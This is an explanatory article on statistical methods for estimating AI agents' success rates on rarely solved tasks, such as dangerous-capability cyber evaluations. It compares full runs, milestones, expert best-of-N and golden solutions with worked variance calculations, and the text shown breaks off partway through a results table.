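# Estimating an AI agent's success rate from expert judgement of its sampled actions

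## Why success rates are hard to measure when success is rare

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that repeatedly prompts it and carries out the actions it writes, such as running a command, executing a program or opening a web page. Each prompt begins a step, in which the model writes a message that usually contains some reasoning and one action. The software then adds the result of that action to the next prompt. An attempt at a task is a series of these steps that ends when the agent gives a final answer or runs out of budget.

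Developers and governments give agents tasks to find out what they can do, including tasks that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as breaking into a company's network. They want to know the task success rate, which is the probability that one unaided attempt completes the task within its limits. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines this rate for a fixed agent configuration and a fixed grader. Under those conditions the rate is a single, generally unknown number, although outcomes vary between attempts because the model chooses its words at random and the environment may behave differently each time. Any change to the prompt, software or grading rule calls for a new estimate.

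### The rate depends on the budget

The limits on an attempt affect the success rate as much as the configuration does. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) stopped every run after 30 messages, capped each message at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and counted an unfinished run as a failure, even if the agent would have succeeded on its next message. The success rate therefore depends on how many messages or tokens, or how much time or money, each attempt is allowed, and evaluators usually publish the rate for one chosen limit.

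That does little harm where the curve flattens early. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget on a set of software engineering tasks from about 16 million tokens to 30 million and gained 0.3 percentage points on average. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million gained 11.7 points. Hacking tasks are more like the mathematics. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) illustrates this with a model whose success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million.

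A small enough token budget can reduce the success rate to zero. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A thousand runs at 10 million tokens would probably all have failed, and would have revealed very little about what the same models could do with more. Any estimate of a success rate should therefore state the limits the agent was run under.

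### Counting full runs

The simplest way to estimate an agent's success rate is to run the whole task many times and divide the number of successes by the number of runs, M. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) calls this the end-to-end method. It is a form of Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates a quantity by averaging random draws. Here each draw is one run, scored 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

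Højmark and colleagues derive how much this estimate varies. If the true rate is p, a single run's score has variance p(1 − p). Adding the scores of M independent runs multiplies the variance by M, and dividing the total by M divides the variance by M², so the estimate has variance p(1 − p)/M. The square root of this variance is the standard deviation, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

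When success is common, a few runs are enough to show that an agent can do a task and to estimate its success rate roughly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each. The estimated success rate is 30%, with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7/10), or about 14 percentage points.

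Suppose an agent's true success rate is 1 in 1,000. The first success then takes 1,000 runs on average. An evaluator who makes only 100 runs has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing no successes and estimating the rate as 0%. Otherwise, at least one run succeeds and the estimate is 1% or more, which is at least ten times too high. Reducing the standard deviation of the estimate to a tenth of the true rate would take about 100,000 runs.

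AISI put the average cost of a run on its cyber tasks at around $10, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price the arithmetic for one model on one task looks like this:

| True success rate | Average wait for the first success | Chance that 100 runs all fail | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one success | Cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 runs | 0.003% | 29 | $290 |
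| 1 in 100 | 100 runs | 37% | 299 | about $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 runs | 90% | 2,995 | about $30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 runs | 99% | 29,956 | about $300,000 |

The numbers of runs in the last two columns give only a good chance of seeing at least one success, which is far from a precise estimate. Actual evaluations use far fewer runs. McFadyen and colleagues made five per task in each test condition, which suited their comparison of budgets across many tasks. On a single task, however, an agent with a 13% success rate will fail all five runs about half the time.

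### What a run of failures leaves open

A record containing only failures rules out fewer possible success rates than it seems to. Anand, Wang and Du (2026), in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, give an example in which the true rate is known exactly. They wrote a simple program that attempts eight operations in random order, on a task where four particular operations must come before the other four. Its chance of picking a valid order is 1 in 70. In one set of 256 runs, it never succeeded. About one in forty such sets should contain no successes, so the result was ordinary bad luck rather than a fault in the program.

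For most tasks, an evaluator could ignore the difference between one success in a thousand and none, but Højmark and colleagues point out that even a low probability of success may be unacceptable when the task is dangerous. This is partly because attempts can be repeated. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of at least one success in n independent attempts as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate per attempt. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability is about 10% for a hundred attempts, 63% for a thousand and 95% for three thousand. Someone who can keep trying may therefore get a success that never occurred in a small evaluation. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that a failure has no consequence beyond the lost attempt, which will not hold for an attacker who is exposed by the first failure.

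Low success rates can also rise quickly, because small gains in reliability at each step compound over a long task. In a 30-step task where any mistake causes failure, an agent that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds about once in 800 attempts, so its full runs would make it look incapable of the task. At 90% per step it would succeed 4% of the time, and at 95% it would succeed 21% of the time.

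AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) records such a jump between models. With their cyber safeguards disabled, the two OpenAI models in the title solved AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved it in none. Sol's failures alone could not show whether its true success rate was 1 in 50, 1 in a million, or zero. An evaluator who could distinguish between these rates would have had some idea of how close models were to solving the network.

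### The order of fallbacks

When success is rare, Phuong and colleagues try four methods in order, moving to the next when one gives no estimate. They begin with full runs. If none succeeds, they divide the task into milestones, which are ordered subtasks, and multiply the separately measured success rates to estimate the rate for the whole task. Milestones may also give no estimate. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unaided runs at each of four milestones on a task called "Implement paper". If the agent cannot pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues use expert best-of-N, in which a human expert picks a useful message from N samples at each step and the agent incurs a penalty for the help. Their last resort is to score a golden solution, a correct solution written by a human.

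Scoring a golden solution requires no successful behaviour from the agent at all. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The evaluator therefore feeds the human's solution through the model and reads off, at each token, the probability that the model would have written exactly that token. Only the tokens of the agent's own messages count, including any reasoning the human wrote on the agent's behalf. Instructions and tool outputs serve as context, and the model is not charged for them. If the solution has T such tokens with probabilities q₁, q₂, …, q_T, the estimate is the product

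q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T.

This is the probability that the agent, on its own, would produce the human's solution word for word if the tools responded as they did for the human. It takes little compute to calculate, and under ordinary sampling it is never exactly zero, which is why it is at the bottom of the list.

The agent's true success rate is the sum of the probabilities of every route that solves the task within the limits. The golden solution is one of those routes, so its probability is a lower bound on the success rate, and the bound can be very loose. Suppose a solution has 20 places where any of ten wordings would work equally well, and a model picks evenly among the ten each time and makes no mistakes. The model always solves the task, but the golden solution's probability is (1/10)²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. Real messages contain many such choices, in the names of files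 and variables as well as in the phrasing of the reasoning. A longer solution also gets a lower probability, even when the extra text is easy.

A lower bound also can't show that a model is safe enough to release. For that, an evaluator needs to know that the model's success rate is below some level. Even if the score from a golden solution is tiny, the true rate could be anywhere above it.

### Bias, variance and calibration

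Any method that estimates the success rate without full runs can be wrong in two ways. It can be biased, meaning that its average estimate differs from the true rate, or it can have high variance, meaning that its estimates differ widely from sample to sample.

Suppose an agent's true success rate is 1%, and one evaluator estimates it from 100 full runs. This estimate is unbiased, because it would average 1% over many repetitions, but its standard deviation is about 1 percentage point. A second evaluator uses a shortcut that always returns between 0.2% and 0.4%, so its estimates vary little but have a bias of about −0.7 points. On any one occasion, the shortcut is more likely to be closer to the truth, because the full runs give exactly 1% only about 37% of the time and otherwise miss by at least a point. Repeating the shortcut would not reduce its bias, although quadrupling the number of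 full runs would halve their standard deviation. For a dangerous task, the shortcut's error is worse because it always makes the agent look less capable than it is.

Højmark and colleagues found that milestones and expert best-of-N both have lower variance than full runs but tend to underestimate the success rate.

Calibration is the agreement between estimates and true success rates over a range of tasks. To check it, Højmark and colleagues plotted each method's estimates for ten tasks against the success rates from 100 full runs per task and looked at how close the points fell to the diagonal, where the two are equal. A method meant for rare successes is hardest to check on the tasks it is meant for, because 100 full runs give only a rough estimate of a low success rate. On the hardest of the ten tasks, the agent reached the right final answer in 3 of 100 runs, and a standard 95% confidence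 interval around that result is 0.6% to 8.5%.

### Where the Expert Completion Ratio comes from

The same researchers proposed an alternative, the Expert Completion Ratio, in a forum post in July 2024. An expert counts how many of the sampled messages make progress at each step, and multiplying the resulting rates gives an estimate of the agent's success rate on the task. In their September 2024 workshop paper, Højmark and colleagues kept the criticism of milestones and expert best-of-N but left out the new method without comment. They instead recommended that future work look to rare-event sampling, a family of techniques for estimating very small probabilities by simulation.

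The case for the Expert Completion Ratio began with the post and its small trial on the same ten tasks. The agent succeeded at least a fifth of the time on nine of them, often enough to measure its success rate with ordinary full runs.

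## Estimating success from milestones

The Expert Completion Ratio multiplies success rates measured on single messages, and the milestone method of Phuong and colleagues does the same with larger pieces of a task. Milestones are easier to study because a program, rather than an expert, can often check whether the agent has passed one.

### The procedure

An evaluator carries out the method in four steps:

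1. Divide the task into subtasks that an agent must pass in a fixed order, ending with the completion of the task, and decide what counts as passing each one.
2. Run the agent N times from the beginning until it passes or fails the first subtask, and record the share of passes.
3. For each later subtask, start the agent as if it had already passed the earlier ones, run it N times and record the share again.
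4. Multiply the shares.

If a run can succeed only by passing milestones M₁ to Mₖ in order, its probability of success is

P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₖ given all the earlier ones).

An agent that passes three milestones at rates of 50%, 20% and 10% therefore gets an estimate of 1%.

Phuong and colleagues made ten runs per milestone, while Højmark and colleagues made 100. An agent that reaches the third milestone in a full run has already used some of its message budget, so Højmark's team recorded how many messages were left after each successful run and started the next milestone with that remainder. Resetting the budget at every milestone would have made the task easier.

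### Where each run starts

To start the agent partway through a task, the evaluator needs a record of the work up to that point. This record can come from a golden solution or from the agent's own runs. In the second case, the evaluator saves every run that passed the previous milestone and picks one at random to continue. Højmark's team did this, and used a human-written solution only when the agent could not pass a milestone at all.

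A golden solution provides a starting point for every milestone, including those that come after one the agent has never passed. But runs from these starting points measure how often the agent can continue a human's work. A tidy human script may be easier to build on than the agent's own, or the agent may do badly with an approach it would not have chosen. In early trials the researchers saw errors in both directions. The method relies on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, that success rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as those from the states an agent reaches in deployment, and running the milestones does not test this assumption.

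They also construct an extreme case in which one hidden factor decides the outcome of every attempt. For example, the factor might be whether the agent settles on a workable plan at the start, which happens 10% of the time. From fresh starts, the agent passes each of two milestones 10% of the time, so multiplying the rates gives an estimate of 1%. But a full run succeeds 10% of the time, because a plan that gets the agent through the first milestone also gets it through the second. Continuing from the agent's own successes would avoid this error, as long as the plan is written down in the saved run.

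Continuing from the agent's own successes gives the right answer on average for runs that pass the milestones in order. The saved runs end in a fair sample of the states in which full runs arrive at the next milestone, so good and bad starting points appear in the right proportions. However, there may be very few saved runs.

### Why the variance falls

Suppose a task has two milestones, each passed 1 time in 20, so the whole task succeeds 1 time in 400, or 0.25%. Of 100 full runs, about 95 fail at the first milestone and provide no information about the second. If each milestone is half of the task, the same compute is enough for 100 runs of each half.

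The 100 full runs have a 78% chance of giving an estimate of zero. With milestones, a typical result is 5 passes out of 100 at each, and multiplying the two pass rates gives an estimate of 0.25%. The chance of an estimate of zero is then about 1%.

The square of one milestone's measured rate averages p² + p(1 − p)/N, which here is 0.0025 + 0.000475 = 0.002975. If the two measurements are independent, the square of their product averages 0.002975². Subtracting the square of the true rate, 0.0025², leaves an exact variance of 2.60 × 10⁻⁶. For 100 full runs, the variance is 0.0025 × 0.9975/100, or 2.49 × 10⁻⁵, which is 9.6 times as high. The researchers simulated the same example ten million times and got a ratio of 9.5. Using milestones lowers the standard deviation from 0.50 percentage points to 0.16.

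This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of milestones. If the evaluator can tell when a full run has failed the first milestone, stopping such runs early would free enough compute for about 190 full runs, and the advantage would shrink to a factor of about five.

Højmark and colleagues prove that milestones never increase the variance when each one gets as many runs as the evaluator would otherwise have made of the whole task. Let pᵢ be the rate at milestone i and p the product of all the rates. They write the variance of the milestone estimate as

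p² × Σ(1/pᵢ − 1)/N,

where Σ means the sum over all milestones, and compare it with p(1 − p)/N for full runs. Dividing both by p²/N, the claim becomes

Σ(1/pᵢ − 1) ≤ 1/p − 1.

The quantity xᵢ = 1/pᵢ − 1 is never negative, and 1/p is the product of all the terms (1 + xᵢ). Multiplying out this product gives 1 + Σxᵢ plus other terms that are never negative, so the inequality holds.

The variance formula in this proof is a first-order approximation that leaves out terms in 1/N² and higher powers. In the example, it gives 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 2.60 × 10⁻⁶. The conclusion also holds for the exact variance, which is the product of all the terms pᵢ² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N, minus p². If we treat 1/N as a variable running from 0 to 1, the variance is a polynomial in 1/N with no negative coefficients, so its graph is convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight line between two of its points. The variance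 is zero when 1/N is 0. When 1/N is 1, each term reduces to pᵢ and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The line between these two points has height p(1 − p)/N, which is the variance of the estimate from N full runs, so the milestone variance is never higher than that.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few milestones. The table keeps the success rate at 1 in 400 and divides the task into more and more equally hard pieces, with 100 runs of each:

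| Milestones | Rate at each milestone | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full runs) | 0.25% | 0.50 points |
| 2 | 5% | 0.16 points |
| 4 | 22% | 0.096 points |
| 8 | 47% | 0.076 points |
| 16 | 69% | 0.069 points |

All of this assumes that the measurements at different milestones are independent and that the agent is equally likely to succeed from any starting point at a given milestone. Either assumption can fail when the evaluator continues from only a few saved runs.

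### The ten-task experiment

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues built ten tasks that favour it. In each task, later subtasks depend on the results of earlier ones. Four are adapted from GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants, and the rest include debugging a script and following a trail of puzzles through folders. The agent ran on GPT-4o in six tasks and on the weaker GPT-3.5 in the other four. The prompt told the agent to submit intermediate results as it worked, and a program checked them.

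The researchers made 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs per milestone, all under the limit of 30 messages. They graded the full runs in two ways. Idealised grading required the agent to submit every correct intermediate value in the right order, as well as the right final answer. Outcome-based grading required only the right final answer. The upper limits in the table come from 97.5% intervals, calculated with a Bayesian method that a later section explains.

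| Task (number of milestones) | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Full runs, milestones enforced | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent_script (2) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| marathon_pace (2) | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| fibonacci_square (3) | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| secret_santa (3) | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| debugging_program (2) | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
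| scavenger_hunt (5) | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| freon_volume (2) | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| collatz_sequence (3) | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| food_sales (2) | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| double_then_double (8) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

With the milestones enforced, the method did well. The full-run rate fell outside the interval on one task, agent_script, and the estimates were on average 1.7 points too low. With outcome-based grading, the full-run rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and all ten estimates were too low, by an average of 13.8 points.

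Two of those seven misses, on marathon_pace and collatz_sequence, are weak evidence. In both, the full-run rate was less than two points above the upper limit, and a rate measured from 100 runs can easily be off by four points. The gaps of 11 to 31 points on food_sales, freon_volume and scavenger_hunt are much less likely to be due to chance.

Because both grading rules applied to the same runs, the difference between the last two columns is also the number of runs in which the agent got the final answer right without submitting every milestone correctly. There were 33 such runs on scavenger_hunt and 33 on freon_volume. Across all ten tasks there were 121, about one in five of the 582 runs with a correct final answer, even though the prompt asked for every intermediate result.

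The estimate for agent_script, where the agent must modify a program, run it and modify it again, was wrong for a different reason. Only 7 of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and the researchers judged all seven solutions to be of poor quality. Every run of the second milestone had to continue from one of these solutions. When the researchers repeated the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate for the whole task rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, compared with a success rate of 1% in the full runs.

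So few starting points can give a misleading estimate. Suppose an agent passes the first milestone 7% of the time, and one in seven of those passes leaves a clean program. If the agent always finishes from a clean program and never finishes otherwise, its true success rate is 1%. But a set of seven saved passes has a 34% chance of containing no clean program, and the estimate will then be zero however many times the evaluator runs the second milestone. The usual interval doesn't account for this error, so it is too narrow.

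The 1% success rate on agent_script comes from one success in 100 runs, which is compatible with any true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The two starting points lead to very different estimates, 0.1% and 4.3%, but both fall within this range, so the experiment can't show which is closer to the true rate.

### Routes that milestones leave out

The milestone method underestimates the success rate under outcome-based grading, mostly because of how it defines a milestone. It measures only how often the agent solves the task by passing the listed subtasks in the listed order, so it misses successes by any other route.

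The order of milestones alone can make a large difference to the estimate. Højmark and colleagues give the example of debugging a large codebase, where several bugs may be equally good places to start. Suppose a program has four bugs, and an agent always fixes them all but in random order. If an evaluator makes the four fixes into milestones in a fixed order, the agent will pass the first 1/4 of the time, the second 1/3, the third 1/2, and the last always. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated success rate of 1 in 24 for an agent that never fails. The "Build product" task from Phuong and colleagues has a milder version of the problem. Its second milestone is to sign up for an online data service and its third is to install a piece of web software, but the agent could just as well install the software first.

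An agent can also skip a milestone, or pass it in a way that the grader does not recognise. In one of the ten tasks, a subtask had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier milestones could still guess the right answer 1 time in 12. Agents sometimes failed to submit a result they had already found, or worked out what a long program would print without running it. On a problem about running speeds, the model calculated in marathons per hour instead of the kilometres per hour that the researchers expected.

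*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a series of web searches in which each new query adds a condition, and counts the task as solved if the answer to the last query is right. An agent using a standard keyword-search tool to look up its past work solved 28% of these tasks, but on average answered only 9% of the queries in a task correctly. It can have got every query right in at most 9% of tasks, because each such task adds 100% to the average. A perfect milestone estimate would therefore have been at most a third of the true success rate. Perhaps the last query is often easier than the earlier ones because it contains all the clues.

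In harder tests, the evaluator may not know the route to success. AISI did not deliberately plant a way into Zero Energy, the simulated network that the two newest OpenAI models solved. The models found their own attack paths, so any list of milestones written beforehand would have described a different attack.

The method works best when there is hardly any way to do the task except by following the milestones. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, the agent must set up a Bitcoin wallet by downloading the software, creating a wallet and generating an address, and no other order makes sense. Among the ten tasks, double_then_double is similar, because the agent has to submit 1, then 2, then 4 and so on. The milestones are therefore the task itself, and the estimate of 95.2% is close to the measured 96% under both grading rules.

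Asking the agent for each intermediate result makes milestones easy to check, but it also reveals what to do next. In developing a weapon, for example, choosing the right experiment might be much harder than carrying it out, and a prompt that lists the milestones reveals which experiment to choose. The ten-task experiment used the same prompt for the full runs and the milestone runs, so the comparison between them is fair. But even the full-run success rates are for an agent that was told the intermediate steps.

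### The share of subgoals reached

Many recent benchmarks also divide tasks into subtasks, but they do so to give partial credit. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's progress on a task as the proportion of its subgoals that it achieves, and credits a 2024 benchmark called AgentBoard with introducing the measure. If the agent achieves subgoal j with probability zⱼ, its expected progress is the average of the zⱼ. The milestone method instead multiplies the rates at which the agent passes each milestone, given that it has passed the earlier ones.

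An average and a product can rank agents in opposite orders. An agent that always achieves nine of ten subgoals but never the tenth has a progress rate of 90% and a success rate of zero. Another agent that achieves all ten half the time and none otherwise scores 50% on both.

The gap can be wide. In *MemoryArena*'s shopping tasks, an agent makes six purchases in sequence, each of which must be compatible with the earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 79% of the purchases right but only 12% of the complete bundles. If each purchase independently had a 79% chance of being right, 24% of bundles would be complete. The actual figure may be lower because some purchases are harder than others, and for a given average success rate, the chance of getting all six right is highest when the rates are equal. *MemoryArena* found that success falls in the later subtasks.

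*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports both kinds of score for 17 models on 46 long computing tasks. The best model, Grok 4.5, earned 51% of the available credit on average but full marks on only 19.6% of tasks. Partial credit was useful because it still separated the ten models that did not get full marks on any task. Across the 17 models, the rank correlation between average credit and the share of tasks passed (those with at least 95% of the credit) was 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

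An agent can also lose progress. Chong and colleagues assume in one of their measures that an agent can't undo a subgoal, whereas *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) recalculates the share after every step and records a loss if, for example, the agent overwrites a correct entry. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) recommends repeated checkpoints for the same reason. An evaluator using milestones has to watch for this too, because a run that passes the second milestone may have broken something the first one required.

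Evaluations of hacking ability commonly report progress as the number of steps completed. The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, has 32 steps. In AISI's April 2026 test, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of 10 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview was finishing 6 of 10. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with AISI's American counterpart, gives an average of 17 steps for the Chinese model Kimi K3, which finished once in ten attempts.

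Such averages do not determine a success rate, because steps can differ in difficulty. If all 32 steps were equally hard and any failure ended the run, an average of 16 completed steps would imply a success rate of about 22%. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs, which would happen about one time in twelve at that rate. Ten runs are too few to establish whether the steps are equally hard, but a single very hard step near the end would produce the same pattern, and it would not show in the average.

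Recording how far each run got does not help either if every run started from the beginning. Suppose that all 10 runs pass the first milestone, 4 pass the second and none pass the third. The conditional rates are 10/10, 4/10 and 0/4, and their product is zero, which is also the share of full runs that succeeded. The two are always equal because the intermediate counts cancel. The milestone method gains its extra precision from the additional runs that start partway through.

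Those runs could also reveal why the open-weight model GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones after keeping pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a result like this doesn't show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or can't sustain a long attack. An evaluator could start GLM-5.2 at step 12 with the earlier work already done. If it then passed the step often, the length of the attack would be the likelier obstacle.

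## Estimating success from how much an expert has to help

Phuong and colleagues fall back on expert best-of-N when the agent never passes a milestone, even from a prepared starting point. A human expert chooses among messages the agent has written, and the estimated success rate falls as the expert has to look further down a ranked list to find a useful one.

### Choosing from a ranked list

Each time the agent is due to write a message, the evaluator does four things:

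1. Sample N messages instead of one, and remove duplicates.
2. Sort them by the probability the model assigns to the whole message, likeliest first.
3. Have the expert read down the list and stop at the first message that should make progress towards the goal.
4. Record its position i, counting from 1, carry out its action and prompt the agent again.

The run succeeds if the agent submits the right answer and fails if it submits a wrong one or runs out of messages. The run cannot continue if none of the N messages is useful.

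As with a golden solution, the probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long messages rank low. A command that ranks near the top of the list on its own may come last when it follows a paragraph of sensible reasoning. The position therefore depends partly on how long the useful messages are.

### The charge in bits

When the expert chooses the message at position i, Phuong and colleagues count this as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, telling someone about an outcome that they expected with probability π takes about −log₂ π bits. The formula for help comes from a prior, which is a set of probabilities fixed in advance. Under this prior, the expert chooses position i with probability 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the top message, then 1/6, 1/12,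 1/20 and so on.

These probabilities add up to 1 over an infinite list, because 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1) and neighbouring terms cancel. Højmark and colleagues call the prior reasonable for this reason, and because it falls as i grows but gives late positions more probability than 1/2ⁱ would. Position 16 needs 8.1 bits under this prior and 16 bits under 1/2ⁱ. These bit counts are also similar to those of a standard code for whole numbers. Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes a simple code that uses 2 log₂ k + 1 bits for the number k, which is 1 bit for position 1 and 9 bits for position 16. However, the prior is not based on any measurement of the agent.

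To turn the total charge into a success rate, the evaluator raises 2 to the power of minus the number of bits. This is the same as multiplying the prior probabilities of the chosen positions. In a four-step run where the expert takes positions 1, 3, 1 and 2, the calculation is:

| Step | Position chosen | Charge in bits | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.585 | 1/12 |
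| 3 | 1 | 1.000 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.585 | 1/6 |
| Whole run | | 8.170 | 1/288 |

The estimate of 1 in 288, or 0.35%, would be correct for a hypothetical agent that picks position i from each list with probability 1/(i(i + 1)) and succeeds only if it picks the expert's choice every time. A real agent writes one message at each step instead of picking from a list, and the message has to be useful but doesn't have to match the expert's choice.

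### Importance sampling

Højmark and colleagues compare the method with importance sampling, an established way of estimating small probabilities. According to *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), it was first used in 1950 to estimate the probability that nuclear particles would penetrate a shield. Ordinary simulation is inefficient for such problems because nearly every sample misses the event and adds a zero to the average, as *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) explains. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution in which the event occurs more often, then weights each hit to correct for the change.

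Let p(x) be the probability of outcome x in the real process and q(x) its probability in the altered one. The correct weight is p(x)/q(x), so an outcome that the altered process produces fifty times as often as the real one counts as a fiftieth of a hit. On average, each outcome x in the event contributes q(x) × p(x)/q(x), which is p(x), so the weighted average equals the event's true probability. This works for any q that is above zero for every outcome in the event.

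Suppose a model at some step writes useful message A with probability 0.8%, useful message B with probability 0.2%, and something useless otherwise, so the useful share is 1%. An evaluator instead draws A 40% of the time, B 40% of the time and something useless 20% of the time. Each A then gets a weight of 0.008/0.4 = 0.02, and each B gets 0.002/0.4 = 0.005. The average is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.01, which matches the true share. With 100 draws, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1 point for 100 ordinary samples.

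*Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (Cohen, 2026) gives the ideal q, which draws only outcomes in the event, in proportion to their real probabilities. In the example, this q draws A 80% of the time and B 20%. Both weights are then exactly 0.01, so a single draw gives the right answer. But setting up this q requires already knowing the event's probability.

### A factor that never exceeds one half

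In expert best-of-N, p(x) is the probability that the model writes message x unaided, and q(x) is the probability that sampling and the expert's choice together produce it. If the expert kept duplicates and picked at random from the useful samples, every useful message would have the same weight p(x)/q(x), equal to the share of the model's messages that are useful divided by the chance that at least one of the N samples is useful. With a useful share of 1% and 16 samples, that chance is about 15%, so the weight is about 6.7%. In the other 85% of cases no sample is useful and the step counts as zero, which brings the average weight down to the useful share of 1%. The Expert Completion Ratio estimates this share directly. If the expert always takes the likeliest useful message, each message's weight is harder to calculate, but the correct weights still average to the useful share, provided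 that steps with no useful sample count as zero.

The method uses 1/(i(i + 1)) in place of p(x)/q(x). Højmark and colleagues point out that this value is at most 1/2, even at a step where almost any message would work and the weight should be close to 1. An agent that is certain to succeed at a ten-step task gets an estimate of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

The factor can also rank steps in the wrong order. Suppose that at one step the model's most likely message is a mistake, which it writes 10% of the time, and its many other possible messages are all useful. The agent makes progress at this step 90% of the time. But when the mistake is in the sample, it is listed first, so the expert chooses position 2 and the factor is 1/6. At another step, the most likely message is right, again with a probability of 10%, and all the others are mistakes. With 16 samples, the right message appears 81% of the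 time, and the factor is then 1/2. That is three times the factor at the first step, even though the agent makes progress at the second step only 10% of the time.

Cohen draws a similar contrast between two measures of how hard something is to find. Guesswork is the number of guesses needed to reach a target by trying candidates from most to least probable. With several acceptable targets, guesswork depends only on the most likely one, whereas the other measure, the chance of hitting a target at random, is the sum of their probabilities. The expert's position i is closer to guesswork, but an agent's success rate depends on the sum.

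At very hard steps, the factor may even be too high. With 16 samples it can't fall below 1/(16 × 17), or 1 in 272, however rarely the model writes something useful. If a share s of messages is useful and useful messages are equally likely to appear anywhere in the list, the expert stops at position i with probability s(1 − s)ⁱ⁻¹. Multiplying by 1/(i(i + 1)) and adding up over the 16 positions gives the average factor:

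| Useful share of messages | Average factor, counting failures as zero | Average factor, leaving failures out |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 43% | 43% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.93% | 6.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.094% | 5.9% |

How the evaluator treats failures therefore matters most when success is rare. On a task with two steps, each with a useful share of 1%, the true rate is 1 in 10,000. About 2% of expert-guided runs would complete both steps, and the average estimate from those runs would be about 1 in 260.

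### Adding trivial steps

Højmark and colleagues argue that no general formula, even one based on past results, can convert bits of expert help into a success rate. Suppose an easy task requires 4 bits and the agent solves it 90% of the time on its own, while a hard task requires 20 bits and the agent solves it 1% of the time. Adding 16 trivial steps to the end of the easy task, such as printing "hello world", raises its total to 20 bits, because the expert spends 1 bit choosing the top message at each step. The agent still succeeds about 90% of the time. Any formula that uses only the number of bits must give both tasks the same success rate, so it must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

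A different prior would not remove the problem. If the top position had a prior probability of 99%, a trivial step would add only 0.0145 bits, but 69 such steps would still add a whole bit. Choosing the top position adds zero bits only if its prior probability is 1, and then choosing any other position adds infinitely many.

The argument doesn't rule out a formula that also uses the number of steps. For example, the evaluator could subtract one bit per step, which doubles every factor. Trivial steps would then not lower the estimate, and the estimate for the four-step run above would rise from 1/288 to 1/18. But this would make moderately difficult steps look too easy, and the errors would multiply over a long task. Under the assumptions of the table, a step where half the messages are useful would get an average factor of 61%, and one where 10% are useful would get 16%.

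The same problem affects comparisons between agents. An agent that puts two commands in one message makes fewer choices than one that sends them separately, so it can get a higher estimated success rate for the same work.

### The test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tried expert best-of-N on the ten tasks they had used for milestones, with three expert-guided runs per task. They left failed runs out of the average because a success probability of zero corresponds to an infinite number of bits. The table compares the results with the success rates from 100 unaided full runs, graded on the final answer only.

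| Task | Full runs | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| agent_script | 3% | 0.8% |
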